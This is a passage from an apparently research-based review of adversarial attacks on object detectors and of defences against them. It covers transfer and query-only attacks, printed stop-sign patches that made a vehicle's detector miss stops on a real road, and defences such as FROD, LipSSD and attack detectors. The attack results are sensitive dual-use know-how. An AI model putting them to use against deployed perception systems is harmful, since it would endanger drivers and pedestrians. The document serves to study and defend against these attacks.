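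Zhang and Wang trained their standard SSD from scratch and its accuracy still collapsed under attack, so clean pre-training can't be the whole explanation. But Li and colleagues show that the starting point affects how robust a detector can become. They trained Faster R-CNN on adversarial VOC images from several starting points, then ran a classification attack with a budget of 8. The table gives AP50 under attack for two common algorithms for updating the weights, SGD and AdamW.

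| Starting point of the base network | SGD | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 15.7 | 18.3 |
| Standard VOC detector | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 29.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, adversarial, weights then frozen | 28.8 | 30.0 |

With SGD, the detector scored nearly twice as high with an adversarially pre-trained base network as with one pre-trained on clean ImageNet images. Most of this advantage disappeared with AdamW at the full learning rate, apparently because fine-tuning overwrote the robust features. Freezing the base network restored the advantage. This is the best evidence here that a detector's robustness depends heavily on its base network, since only the layers that turn features into classes and boxes were still being trained.

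All these detectors went through adversarial training on VOC, so the comparison doesn't show whether a robust base network would stay robust after ordinary fine-tuning. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) give some reason to doubt it in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*. They fine-tuned EfficientDet detectors on clean COCO images for up to 300 epochs (passes through the data), starting from either ordinary base networks or ones pre-trained with adversarial images or a method called Noisy Student. The networks pre-trained in these two ways were better ImageNet classifiers than the ordinary ones, but the detectors built on them were no better on clean COCO images or on images with natural corruptions such as blur. This evidence is indirect, because natural corruptions are much milder than adversarial attacks.

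### Why an attack on one task harms the other

The first-order derivation also gives the damage that an attack does to a task it doesn't target. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the classification loss and $g_l$ that of the localization loss. A one-step classification attack uses $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_c)$, so the localization loss changes by about

$$\epsilon\sum_i g_{l,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{c,i})$$

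Where the two gradients have the same sign, the attack raises both losses. Where the signs differ, it lowers the localization loss. Take an image with only four pixel values and the gradients

$$g_c=(0.4,\,-0.3,\,0.2,\,-0.1),\qquad g_l=(0.2,\,-0.1,\,-0.1,\,-0.2)$$

The classification attack moves the values by $\epsilon(+1,-1,+1,-1)$. This raises the localization loss by $(0.2+0.1-0.1+0.2)\epsilon=0.4\epsilon$, two-thirds of the $0.6\epsilon$ increase from a direct localization attack, even though the two attacks move the third value in opposite directions. The localization attack raises the classification loss by $0.6\epsilon$, compared with $1.0\epsilon$ for a direct classification attack.

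Much weaker agreement can still matter in a full-sized image. Suppose the signs agree on entries that make up 55% of the localization gradient's total size and disagree on the rest. The classification attack then has 10% of the effect of a direct localization attack. If the gradient entries are of similar size, this is about 50 times the typical effect of random noise.

An attacker can also avoid damaging localization. In the four-value example, reversing the last change gives $\epsilon(+1,-1,+1,+1)$. The classification loss still rises by $0.8\epsilon$, but the localization loss doesn't change. A classification attack is therefore likely, but not certain, to damage localization too.

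### The shared base network and non-maximum suppression

Zhang and Wang attribute the success of single-task attacks to the shared base network and to NMS.

The chain rule shows what sharing a base network does. Let $J$ be the table of numbers that gives how much each feature changes per grey level at each pixel value. If $u_c$ and $u_l$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared features, then

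$$g_c=J^{\top}u_c,\qquad g_l=J^{\top}u_l$$

If changing a few pixels can shift many features, both task gradients are likely to have large entries at those pixels. The signs of these entries can still differ, because $u_c$ and $u_l$ depend on how each task uses the features. Sharing a base network therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that a perturbation aimed at one task will also harm the other.

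NMS can add damage only in the final output. Neither loss includes it, so it doesn't affect the task gradients. It also can't explain the fall in the candidate scores, because Zhang and Wang measured those scores before NMS.

That leaves the shared base network as the obvious explanation for the fall, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Adversarial images often fool networks that share no weights, so attacking one task might damage the other even if each had its own base network. Training a detector with separate base networks and comparing how far the damage spreads would test this, but Zhang and Wang didn't run that comparison.

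Li and colleagues' transfer attacks come closest to separating the two possibilities. They trained detectors on adversarial images, then computed perturbations on one detector and applied them to another. DN-DETR with a ResNet-50 base network scored 33.9 and 34.0 AP50 under attacks from two other ResNet-50 detectors, and 35.3 to 35.9 under attacks from detectors with a different base network. The attacks were slightly more harmful when both detectors had the same type of base network, but these detectors didn't share one set of weights as SSD's two tasks do.

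Training a network on more tasks can also make it harder to attack. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) analyses networks in which several tasks share a base network. If the tasks' gradients are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and the network's first-order vulnerability is proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ tasks. A second task would therefore reduce it by about 29%. A detector probably gains less, because its labels and boxes describe the same objects and attacks on one harm the other.

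### What the gradient plots can establish

Zhang and Wang made a scatter plot of the task gradients, with $g_c$ on the horizontal axis, $g_l$ on the vertical axis, and one dot for each pixel value. They observed that the two gradients have different ranges and that the dots don't lie along the diagonal. They concluded that the gradients share some directions but are "not fully aligned".

$g_c$ and $g_l$ conflict only where their entries have opposite signs, in the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the plot. Dots can lie off the diagonal without any conflict. If $g_c$ were exactly ten times $g_l$, every dot except those at zero would be off the diagonal, but the two attacks would be identical. Measuring how much damage crosses from classification to localization would require adding up the sizes of the $g_l$ entries in those two quarters and comparing the sum with the total for all entries.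 Zhang and Wang don't report this sum or a correlation, and the sum is hard to estimate by eye because thousands of dots overlap.

The difference in range matters only when an attack combines the losses, because a single-task attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. An attack on the summed loss uses the sign of $g_c+g_l$, so where the two gradients have opposite signs, the sum takes the sign of the larger entry. If one loss has much larger gradients, the combined attack is almost the same as attacking that loss alone.

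Chen and colleagues suggest that this misalignment explains why generating training images by attacking the summed loss worked about as well as attacking the classification loss alone, or worse. The conflicting gradients would partly cancel and produce weak adversarial images. Cancellation does limit the combined attack. In the four-value example, it raises the total loss by $1.4\epsilon$, less than the $1.6\epsilon$ that two separate attacks would together add to their own losses. But to first order, no single-task attack can raise the total loss by more than the combined attack does. The classification attack also raises it by $1.4\epsilon$, and the localization attack by only $1.2\epsilon$. Cancellation alone therefore can't explain why the combined attack would give worse training images. The cause could be curvature in the loss, or the images with the highest total loss may not be the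 most useful for training.

Zhang and Wang's other picture uses t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional data in two dimensions so that similar items tend to be close together. They began with one clean image, chose many random starting points within the budget, and from each point ran an attack on one of the two losses. Each dot is one of the resulting images. The classification and localization dots partly overlap, but each kind also has regions of its own.

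The t-SNE plot is good evidence that the two attacks often perturb this image differently. It is weaker evidence about the overlap, because reducing 270,000 dimensions to two can put dissimilar images side by side. Distances between separate groups are also unreliable, and the layout depends on the method's settings. One image can't show how common either pattern is across a dataset.

Attacking a detector's classification loss can damage localization even if t-SNE puts the perturbations from classification and localization attacks in separate groups. Suppose one perturbation of each kind uses the full budget at every pixel value, and the two have the same sign at 55% of those values. They are only about 5% closer together than two unrelated perturbations, so t-SNE might well separate them. If the gradient entries are similar in size, the classification attack would still do 10% as much damage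 to localization as a direct attack. The separate groups Choi and Tian found for YOLOv4 are therefore weak support for their conclusion that attacking one loss is unlikely to harm both tasks.

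## Does the weakness matter when the attacker cannot see the model or edit the pixels?

Standard detectors score near zero when the attacker has the detector's parameters and can change any pixel of the stored image. Some real attackers can do both. A person who uploads a picture to a service that screens images controls every pixel of the file, and the service may be built on a detector whose weights anyone can download. Someone who wants a passing car to miss a stop sign usually has to guess at the model and can change only what is in front of the camera.

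### Attacks computed on a different detector

An attacker without the model can try a transfer attack, but early ones worked badly against detectors. *Transferable adversarial attacks for image and video object detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2019) lists weak transfer to other kinds of detector as one of the two main limitations of attacks at the time. Winter and colleagues found that TOG transfers poorly even between two implementations of YOLOv3. Its untargeted version reduced the mAP of TOG's own YOLOv3 to almost zero, but lowered the other implementation's mAP only from 75.84 to 59.47.

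OSFD, the newer attack that distorts a network's internal features, transfers much better. The table shows the percentage of clean mAP that each standard detector lost to OSFD perturbations that Winter and colleagues computed on a different detector.

| Target (base network) | Clean mAP | Computed on YOLOv3 | Computed on Faster R-CNN | Computed on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 78.9 | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
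| DETR (ResNet-50) | 80.3 | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | 86.9 | 85.5% | 77.6% | – |
| YOLOX (CSPNet) | 87.5 | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| DINO (Swin-L) | 89.6 | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Four of the five detectors lost most of their accuracy to an attacker who had never seen them. DINO lost at most 40.2%, and less than 5% under the benchmark's other attacks.

Winter and colleagues' conclusion from this, that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors, is too broad. DETR is a transformer and lost about 90%, and Mask R-CNN with its transformer base network lost at least 77%. Under EBAD, the mislabelling attack, DETR lost about half its score, while YOLOX, which is convolutional, lost only about 12%. Resistance to EBAD follows clean accuracy more closely than the use of transformers, but five detectors are too few to confirm this pattern.

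DINO isn't inherently robust. When Jayasundara and colleagues computed perturbations directly on a DINO with the same type of base network, it lost nearly all of its accuracy. DINO seems to have done well in the transfer tests because the attacker had no good substitute for it. The closest substitute was the Swin-based Mask R-CNN, and perturbations computed on it did the most damage of those transferred to DINO.

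The type of base network matters for the other detectors too. Perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN, which has a ResNet-50 base network, were the most harmful of the three kinds to FCOS and DETR, which also use ResNet-50. Perturbations computed on YOLOv3 worked better against Mask R-CNN, YOLOX and DINO, which use other base networks.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern among robust detectors, using a classification attack with a budget of 4 on COCO. Their robust Faster R-CNN with a ConvNeXt base network scored 55.4 AP50 on clean images and 32.4 under direct attack. Perturbations computed on an FCOS with the same type of base network lowered its score to 36.3, which is 83% of the drop caused by the direct attack. Perturbations from three detectors with ResNet-50 base networks lowered it only to between 41.0 and 42.6, or 56% to 63% of that drop. They conclude that attacks transfer more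 easily between detectors that share a base network than between detectors with different ones.

The detectors may have had more in common than the design of the base network. Training started from base-network weights pre-trained on ImageNet and changed them slowly, at a tenth of the usual learning rate, so two detectors that start from the same weights will probably end with similar ones. If that explains part of the effect, a company that builds a private detector on a public base network gives attackers a good substitute for that detector.

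Zhang and Wang tested transferred attacks only on a robust detector, so their results don't show whether such attacks harm standard ones. They computed DAG and RAP perturbations on five other detectors and applied them to their robust SSD, which scored between 49.1 and 49.5 mAP. In their main results, the robust SSD scored 48.0 on clean images, so the transferred perturbations did no measurable harm. (An attack shouldn't raise the score, so the two figures may come from different training runs.) The standard SSD might have withstood the same perturbations, in which case robust training wouldn't explain the result.

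In each of these transfer studies, the detectors learned from the same kind of photographs (COCO in Winter and colleagues' case), so a private detector trained on other data could be harder to attack. All these attacks also still require editing the image, and OSFD took an average of 44 seconds to compute each perturbation, far too slow for live video.

### Attacks that need only the detector's answers

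Some attackers can't see inside the model but can send it images and read the scores it returns. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, tested whether this access is enough to find a harmful patch. They counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence in its original top class fell by at least 0.25 and ended below 0.10. The attack succeeded on 77.5% of images for YOLOv5, 89.7% for Faster R-CNN and 59.1% for YOLOS, a transformer. The typical patch covered about 8% of the image for YOLOv5 and YOLOS, and about 1% for Faster R-CNN.

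Some of this success may come from the patch simply covering part of the object, since the search is weighted towards locations on or near objects. The number of queries the attack needs is also uncertain, because MohajerAnsari and colleagues give the median for YOLOv5 as 49 in one place and 1,079 in another. Either is feasible against a service that doesn't restrict queries, but a car doesn't report its confidence scores to bystanders.

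They also printed one patch, put it on a bottle, and photographed it under four conditions. Without the patch, YOLOv5 recognized the bottle with over 90% confidence. With it, the detector reported a chair and a television monitor in the two photographs of the original bottle. On two previously unseen bottles, it still reported a bottle but put the box in the wrong place. Four photographs are only enough to show that the effect can survive printing.

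### The stop-sign dispute

Researchers were unsure for a while whether printed patterns could fool a detector at all. In 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois filmed adversarial stop signs outdoors and found that the patterns barely affected the detector. They suggested that the camera's movement was the reason. As a car approaches, the sign looks larger and its angle changes, so a pattern that works in one frame may fail in the next.

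Other researchers soon produced patterns that fooled image classifiers over a range of sizes and angles. Evtimov and colleagues fooled them with real stop signs, some covered by a printed poster and some with stickers. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of those signs. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs and, in the videos, found altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues give no detection rates and say the effects are so strong that significance tests would be pointless.

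They explain that Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each sign closely and shrunk it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. Cropping and resizing remove most of the variation in distance and angle that was supposed to make the test hard. A detector has to locate the sign itself, and the box it draws is rarely exact, so the pattern reaches the classification layers shifted and rescaled. The detector also uses pixels from around the sign. A physical pattern would have to work despite all of this and changes in light.

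Lu and colleagues also doubted on theoretical grounds that one pattern could work from many viewpoints. They reasoned that adversarial images must be rare among natural ones, since networks score well on ordinary test sets. The pattern would work only if these rare errors were arranged so that they persist as the viewpoint changes. They saw no good reason to expect this and thought the close cropping was a simpler explanation.

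These are sound reasons to doubt the particular signs, but the experiment couldn't test whether other signs would work better. Evtimov and colleagues had designed the patterns to fool two small classifiers, so running detectors on them tested whether the attack transferred. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical example that fooled a detector, and wrote that they weren't claiming detectors were immune.

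That changed within months, when three of the four Illinois researchers published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) in December. The following April, *ShapeShifter* (2018) reported printed stop signs that fooled an off-the-shelf Faster R-CNN. The group that had made the original signs followed with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), which reports that their earlier patterns were not enough to fool detectors. Their new posters and stickers made a detector ignore a stop sign in scenes that varied in distance, location and perspective. Other stickers, which look meaningless to people, made it detect stop signs that were not there.

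So Lu and colleagues were right about the signs they tested, but a moving camera is not a general defence. It does force the attacker to make much larger changes. According to *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, attacks on detectors need large perturbations so that the camera can capture them, and these stand out on a traffic sign because its surface is so uniform. The changes in *ShapeShifter* are overt enough that a person would probably notice them, but they would still see a stop sign.

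Researchers have since tried many other surfaces. MohajerAnsari and colleagues list a 40-centimetre-wide printed square, held or worn at the torso, that lowered YOLOv2's average precision on people from 100% to 25.5%. The perfect starting score suggests that the test used the detector's own clean detections as the ground truth. They also list a translucent sticker on the camera lens that made a detector miss 42.3% of stop signs in a physical test, although an attacker who can reach the lens could also cover it. Other attacks print a texture over a whole garment or car so that part of the pattern is visible from any side.

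### Physical attacks in a simulator

Physical tests are hard to compare because lighting and camera angles differ between them. Winter and colleagues left physical attacks out of their benchmark for this reason. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) moved the tests into CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers applied the patterns from 23 published attacks to simulated vehicles, people and traffic signs. They then ran 48 detectors, including one-stage, two-stage and transformer designs, on the resulting images in more than 8,000 evaluations.

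The simulator can repeat a scene exactly, changing only the object's surface. Lian and colleagues vary the weather, the position of the sun, and the camera's distance and angle, the conditions that Lu and colleagues expected to defeat physical patterns. Each scene also has a clean version and one with random noise on the object. The noise version serves as a control because any unusual paintwork might make a car harder to recognize.

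They define the attack success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=1-\frac{M_{attack}}{M_{clean}}$$

where $M$ is a detection score. They recommend average recall for $M$. If a detector finds 90% of the clean cars and 30% of the painted ones, the success rate is 67%. Recall ignores false detections, so this choice suits attacks that hide objects and would understate one that invents them.

PADetBench simulates its patterns, so they never pass through a printer or a real lens. It is therefore better for comparing attacks and detectors than for predicting how often an attack would work on a street.

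### A stop sign on a real road

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a printed patch outdoors by fixing it to a stop sign on a private road and driving towards it from 20 metres away with a camera on the vehicle. The detector was a small YOLO trained on COCO without any defence. They counted the attack as successful in a frame if the detector missed the sign, mislabelled it or placed its box badly.

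| Distance to the sign | Frames in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 20–12 m | 0% |
| 12–8 m | 78% |
| 8–4 m | 100% |
| 4–1 m | 46% |

Beyond 12 metres, the camera couldn't capture the pattern in enough detail. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop at close range to the rarity of close-ups among the images used to design the patch. Lu and colleagues had thought it more likely that a physical pattern would fool a detector "just occasionally", under the right viewing conditions. The patch worked in every frame over a four-metre stretch but had no effect for the first eight metres of the approach.

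A car travelling at 20 km/h covers those eight metres in about 1.4 seconds, enough time for a camera running at 10 frames per second to record the sign 14 times. A driving system that stores its earlier detections could still stop.

To test a whole driving system, Wu and colleagues simulated a car that begins to brake once it has detected the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them in a row. The car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h without a patch, but with one, the undefended car did worse at higher speeds. Matching the patch's brightness to its surroundings weakened the attack, but at 40 km/h the car still missed more than half of its stops at a 60% match and more than 10% at a full match. A car with a different braking rule, or with a map that includes the sign, might not have missed them.

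The patch also worked with equipment that Wu and colleagues didn't control. In a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, a car drove at 20 km/h, and its wide-angle camera made the sign smaller in the picture. Two versions of the patch succeeded in 75.9% and 71.9% of frames against the same undefended YOLO.

In these tests, the attacker couldn't edit pixels but did know the model, because Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who designs the patch against the undefended detector. OSFD's results are for an attacker who has full control of the pixels but doesn't know the model. There is much less evidence about the case most people have in mind, a printed pattern against an unknown detector in a moving car. Failure rates from either kind of test may not apply to that case.

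### Fog, blur and other accidents

Physical attacks depend on weather and light, which makes them easy to confuse with ordinary bad conditions. The difference is in who chooses the change. With $L$ as the detector's loss, the three kinds of test measure

$$\text{pixel attack:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta)\Big]$$

$$\text{physical attack:}\quad \max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[L(v(p))\big]$$

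$$\text{natural corruption:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[L(c(x))\big]$$

An attacker who can edit the pixels picks the worst perturbation $\delta$ for each image $x$. A physical attacker picks one pattern $p$ and can't control the distance, angle or light of each view $v$. Tests on common corruptions involve no attacker, and the score is an average over corruptions $c$ such as fog or motion blur. Domain shift is similar to these corruptions, because a detector trained on sunny city streets may do badly on snowy country roads even though nobody chose the conditions to make it fail.

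Suppose a detector misses a sign under 10 of 1,000 possible patterns of faint noise. Its average failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who can find one of the ten makes it fail every time. A low average failure rate is therefore weak evidence about the worst case. DETR, for example, withstood random noise but not an optimized perturbation of the same size.

A good worst-case score doesn't guarantee a good average score either. Thick fog can change pixel values by far more than 8, so a detector that withstands every perturbation within the budget may still fail in fog. Researchers therefore use separate benchmarks for natural conditions. Lian and colleagues cite one for detection in distorted images and bad weather, and another for 3D detection with corrupted camera and lidar data.

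### Whether an attacker would bother

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises a more basic objection. Designing an adversarial stop sign takes effort and expertise, while anyone can put a bag over a sign or knock it down. Wind also blows signs over, some junctions lack signs they should have, and people wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Cars have to be safe in all these cases, so they already need control systems that can cope with missed or false signs.

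This argument is strong for hiding stop signs but weaker where the attacker gains from not being noticed. Someone will soon remove a bag from a sign, but stickers that look like graffiti could stay up for months and affect every car that uses the same detector. There is also no equally simple substitute for stickers that make a detector report a false stop sign but mean nothing to human drivers. Nor does the objection apply to someone who uploads an altered file, since they can edit every pixel and want the picture to look normal.

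*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* also questions whether a sign classifier that resists tiny perturbations is worth having if it makes more mistakes on unaltered signs. The same question applies to detectors, because Zhang and Wang's robust SSD scored 24 points lower than their standard one on clean images. A carmaker using it would accept many more ordinary errors on every journey in return for protection against an attack that most of its cars may never face.

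## Can the gap be closed without training on adversarial images?

Adversarial training reduced the accuracy of Zhang and Wang's SSD on clean images so much that a remedy that avoided all or most of that loss would be valuable. Some researchers have tried to build robustness into the detector by other means. Others leave the detector unchanged and add a system that flags attacked images or recovers the objects an attack has hidden.

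### Starting from a robust classifier

Image classifiers already trained on adversarial images are publicly available. Awais, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) tested in *FROD* whether a detector inherits robustness from such a classifier. They used one as the base network of RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, and trained the detector on clean VOC images. Ten PGD steps on the classification loss, with a budget of 8, lowered its mAP from 59.6 to 0.4. With an ordinary base network, mAP fell from 64.8 to 0.01.

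Training on clean images erased the classifier's robustness, an effect Awais and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. The usual procedure retrains three of the base network's four blocks of layers. Retraining more blocks raised mAP on clean images but lowered robustness, so FROD retrains at most one.

FROD also changes batch normalization, which rescales features using averages collected from earlier images. Detector training usually freezes these averages at their values from the classifier's training. Updating them on the detection images raised mAP under attack from 10.2 to 20.3 and clean mAP from 64.1 to 67.1. Neither this change nor the previous one slows training.

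A second version, FROD-DAT, adds an imitation loss, which penalizes the base network for drifting away from a frozen copy of the robust classifier:

$$\mathcal{L}_{imi}=\sum_{l}\big\|f^{\,l}_{\theta}(x)-f^{\,l}_{\theta'}(x)\big\|_p$$

Here $f^{\,l}$ is the output of block $l$, $\theta$ the current weights and $\theta'$ the frozen ones. FROD-DAT also uses delayed adversarial training. On VOC, it trains on clean images for the first 30 of the 50 epochs and on images perturbed by a one-step attack for the rest. Awais and colleagues found that robustness improved as they delayed the switch up to about epoch 35, and declined when they switched later.

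The table gives their VOC results at a budget of 8. Class-wise adversarial training is a 2021 method that balances the loss across object classes.

| Training method | Clean mAP | Classification attack, 1 step | Classification attack, 10 steps | Localization attack, 10 steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 1× |
| Zhang and Wang's method, faster version | 46.6 | 31.1 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 2.78× |
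| Class-wise adversarial training | 51.3 | 32.5 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 13.47× |
| FROD | 67.1 | 49.8 | 20.2 | 35.8 | 1× |
| FROD-DAT | 64.8 | 53.4 | 25.2 | 41.9 | 1.91× |

Awais and colleagues write that FROD is more robust than class-wise adversarial training, but under their ten-step classification attack FROD scores 20.2 and class-wise adversarial training scores 22.4. FROD's advantage is on clean images, where it scores 16 points higher. The rows in this comparison may not all come from the same set-up, because the standard detector here scores 75.2 on clean images, while the one in the base-network experiment scored 64.8.

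The one-step results make FROD look much stronger than it is. Its score fell from 49.8 to 20.2 when the attack was increased from one step to ten, and more steps might lower it further. The value of the imitation loss is also unclear. Changing its weight between 0.1 and 1 made little difference, but that comparison did not include a run without the loss.

FROD still depends on adversarial images, because it builds on a classifier whose developers trained on them. The detector's developers can reuse that work, but FROD's more robust version still needs 20 epochs of adversarial training. Li and colleagues also start from robust base networks, but use adversarial images throughout the detector's training.

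### Limiting how much each layer can amplify a change

The detector in *LipSSD* needs no adversarial images at all. It is an SSD whose layers have a fixed limit on how much they can amplify a change in their input. A network $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz if, for every image $x$ and every perturbation $\delta$,

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The L2 norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of a vector's squared entries. Computing the smallest valid $L$ for a deep network is intractable, but multiplying the layers' individual limits on amplification gives an upper bound. Twenty layers that can each double a change could together amplify it by a factor of about a million. If each layer has a limit of 1, the whole network can't amplify any change.

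For a convolutional layer, the limit is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most that the layer can stretch any input. Capping this value alone would leave the smaller singular values free to shrink useful signals and gradients as they pass through many layers. LipSSD instead pushes all of them towards 1. After scaling the reshaped weights $M$ so that no singular value exceeds 1, it repeats the step

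$$M_{t+1}=\tfrac{3}{2}M_t-\tfrac{1}{2}M_tM_t^{\top}M_t$$

Each step turns a singular value $s$ into $(3s-s^3)/2$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. A final scaling factor keeps the convolution itself within the limit. LipSSD also replaces ReLU with GroupSort, which preserves the size of the gradient by sorting the numbers within small groups instead of setting negative ones to zero.

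Two parts of SSD don't meet the Lipschitz limit of 1. One pooling layer can triple the size of a change in its input, because its windows overlap and each input value feeds up to nine of them ($\sqrt{9}=3$). The layers that predict box corrections have no limit, since it is an open question how well Lipschitz networks can predict continuous quantities such as coordinates.

During training, a temperature $\tau$ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness by changing the classification loss to

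$$\mathcal{L}^{\tau}=\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\tau f(x),y\big)$$

where CE is the usual classification loss and $f(x)$ the raw class scores. With two classes, let $s$ be the true class's lead over the other. The slope of the loss with respect to $s$ then has size $1/(1+e^{\tau s})$. At a lead of 1, this is 0.00005 for $\tau=10$, so training has almost no reason to increase the lead. For $\tau=0.1$ it is 0.475, and training keeps pushing the lead up.

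A large lead protects the label because an attack on an $L$-Lipschitz network can reduce the lead by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2$. If $L=1$, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 2.1 can overturn a lead of 3. However, training with a low temperature puts more emphasis on widening leads for easy objects and less on getting hard ones right. In the *LipSSD* experiments, lower temperatures reduced clean accuracy and increased robustness. Robustness to localization attacks improved too, although the temperature appears only in the classification loss. Changes to the shared base network would explain this.

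The attack budgets are also L2 norms, with pixel values on a 0 to 1 scale, so they can't be compared with a budget of 8 out of 255. On a 300 by 300 image, an L2 budget of 3 lets an attacker change every value by about 1.5 grey levels, or change only nine values from black to full brightness. Changing every value by 8 grey levels would require an L2 budget of 16.3.

The table includes SLipSSD, a variant that rescales the layers' outputs to gain accuracy but has a looser limit. LARD is a dataset of runway images from flight simulators, most of which show a single, very small runway. All scores are mAP at the 0.5 threshold, and LARD's scores under attack come from 1,000 randomly chosen test images.

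| Dataset and L2 budget | Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Localization attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| VOC, 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| KITTI, 1 | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
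| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| LARD, 1 | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| LARD, 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

On VOC, which has twenty classes, LipSSD loses 22 points of clean mAP, nearly as much as Zhang and Wang's robust detector. It loses at most three points on KITTI, which has three classes, and on LARD, which has one. The attacks on KITTI and LARD are also very faint. Images in both datasets are 1,024 by 1,024, so an L2 budget of 1, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about 0.14 grey levels. Even so, LipSSD loses more than three-quarters of its clean score on LARD under the classification and localization attacks. When the KITTI budget is raised to 3, LipSSD scores 48.9 under the localization attack, compared with 7.0 for the standard SSD.

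With the same approach, FCOS's score on LARD under a classification attack rose from 16.0 to 67.1, while its score on clean images fell from 96.5 to 88.8.

Training takes about twice as long as for a standard SSD and can't start from ordinary pre-trained weights, but the finished detector runs at normal speed. The tests are fair in that the white-box attacks, which run for 40 to 100 steps, compute their gradients through the limits. The limits are part of the network, so an attacker has no separate defence to discover.

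### Flagging attacked images

A car that recognized an attacked image could slow down or rely on other sensors. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* proposes comparing a detector's output with that of an instance segmentation model. An object is consistent if both models report it with the same label and in roughly the same place. If the detector reports $N_{det}$ objects, the segmentation model reports $N_{seg}$, and $n$ of them match, the image's consistency score simplifies to

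$$C=\frac{2n}{N_{det}+N_{seg}}$$

If one model detects ten objects, the other detects eight, and six match, $C$ is 0.67. The system flags any image whose score is below a chosen threshold.

The test covered 30 pairs of models on driving images from the BDD100K dataset, using attacks with 40 PGD steps and a budget of 16. The metric was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random attacked image looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Every pair scored above 85%, and the best reached 99.9%. The best pairs had similar designs and base networks, even though an attack on one model usually harms a similar one. The attacks did harm both models, but they caused different errors in each, and those differences revealed the attack.

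The study also tested an attacker who knows about the comparison and adds a loss term that rewards similar outputs. On a pair with different base networks, this attack raised the average consistency score to 0.52, compared with 0.34 for an attack designed only to fool both models and 0.91 for clean images. Both models' mAP stayed below 3. Even with nearly all the weight on similarity, the AUC was 95%.

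A better attack probably exists, because the similarity term compares the models' raw proposals while the defence compares their final outputs, and all these attacks try to disrupt detection across the whole image. An attacker who hid one pedestrian from both models and changed nothing else would not lower the score, because the score measures the models' agreement, not their accuracy. False alarms are also a difficulty, since a rate of 1% at ten frames per second would mean 360 an hour.

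Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, detect attacks without a second perception model. A normal detector has one output per class, while theirs gives every class a codeword of ones and zeros, with any two codewords differing in exactly half their positions. The detector predicts each position separately, so an attack can easily produce a combination that matches no class.

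Suppose four classes have the codewords 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001. A prediction of 1010 decodes to a probability of 1 for the second class. If an attack flips the last digit, the prediction becomes 1011, and the decoding formula gives the four classes 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. A probability can't be negative, so the decoder moves to the nearest valid set, which is 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 1/3. The absolute changes add up to 1, and this sum measures the prediction's inconsistency. The original prediction needed no change, so its inconsistency is 0. In the version that works best for object detection, a small network trained on clean images estimates the inconsistency expected at a given confidence level. The system flags images whose estimation error is far from the average on clean training images.

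With Faster R-CNN on VOC, the AUC was 93.8% to 94.7% for untargeted, fabrication and mislabelling attacks, but only 70.6% for vanishing attacks, possibly because a vanished object looks like a confident and consistent prediction of "no object". For random noise the AUC was close to 50%, which brought the overall figure down to 74.4%. Missing the noise matters less, since weak noise does little damage. The codewords lowered accuracy only slightly (40.4 on COCO's main score, versus 41.0 for an ordinary detector) and added almost no computing time.

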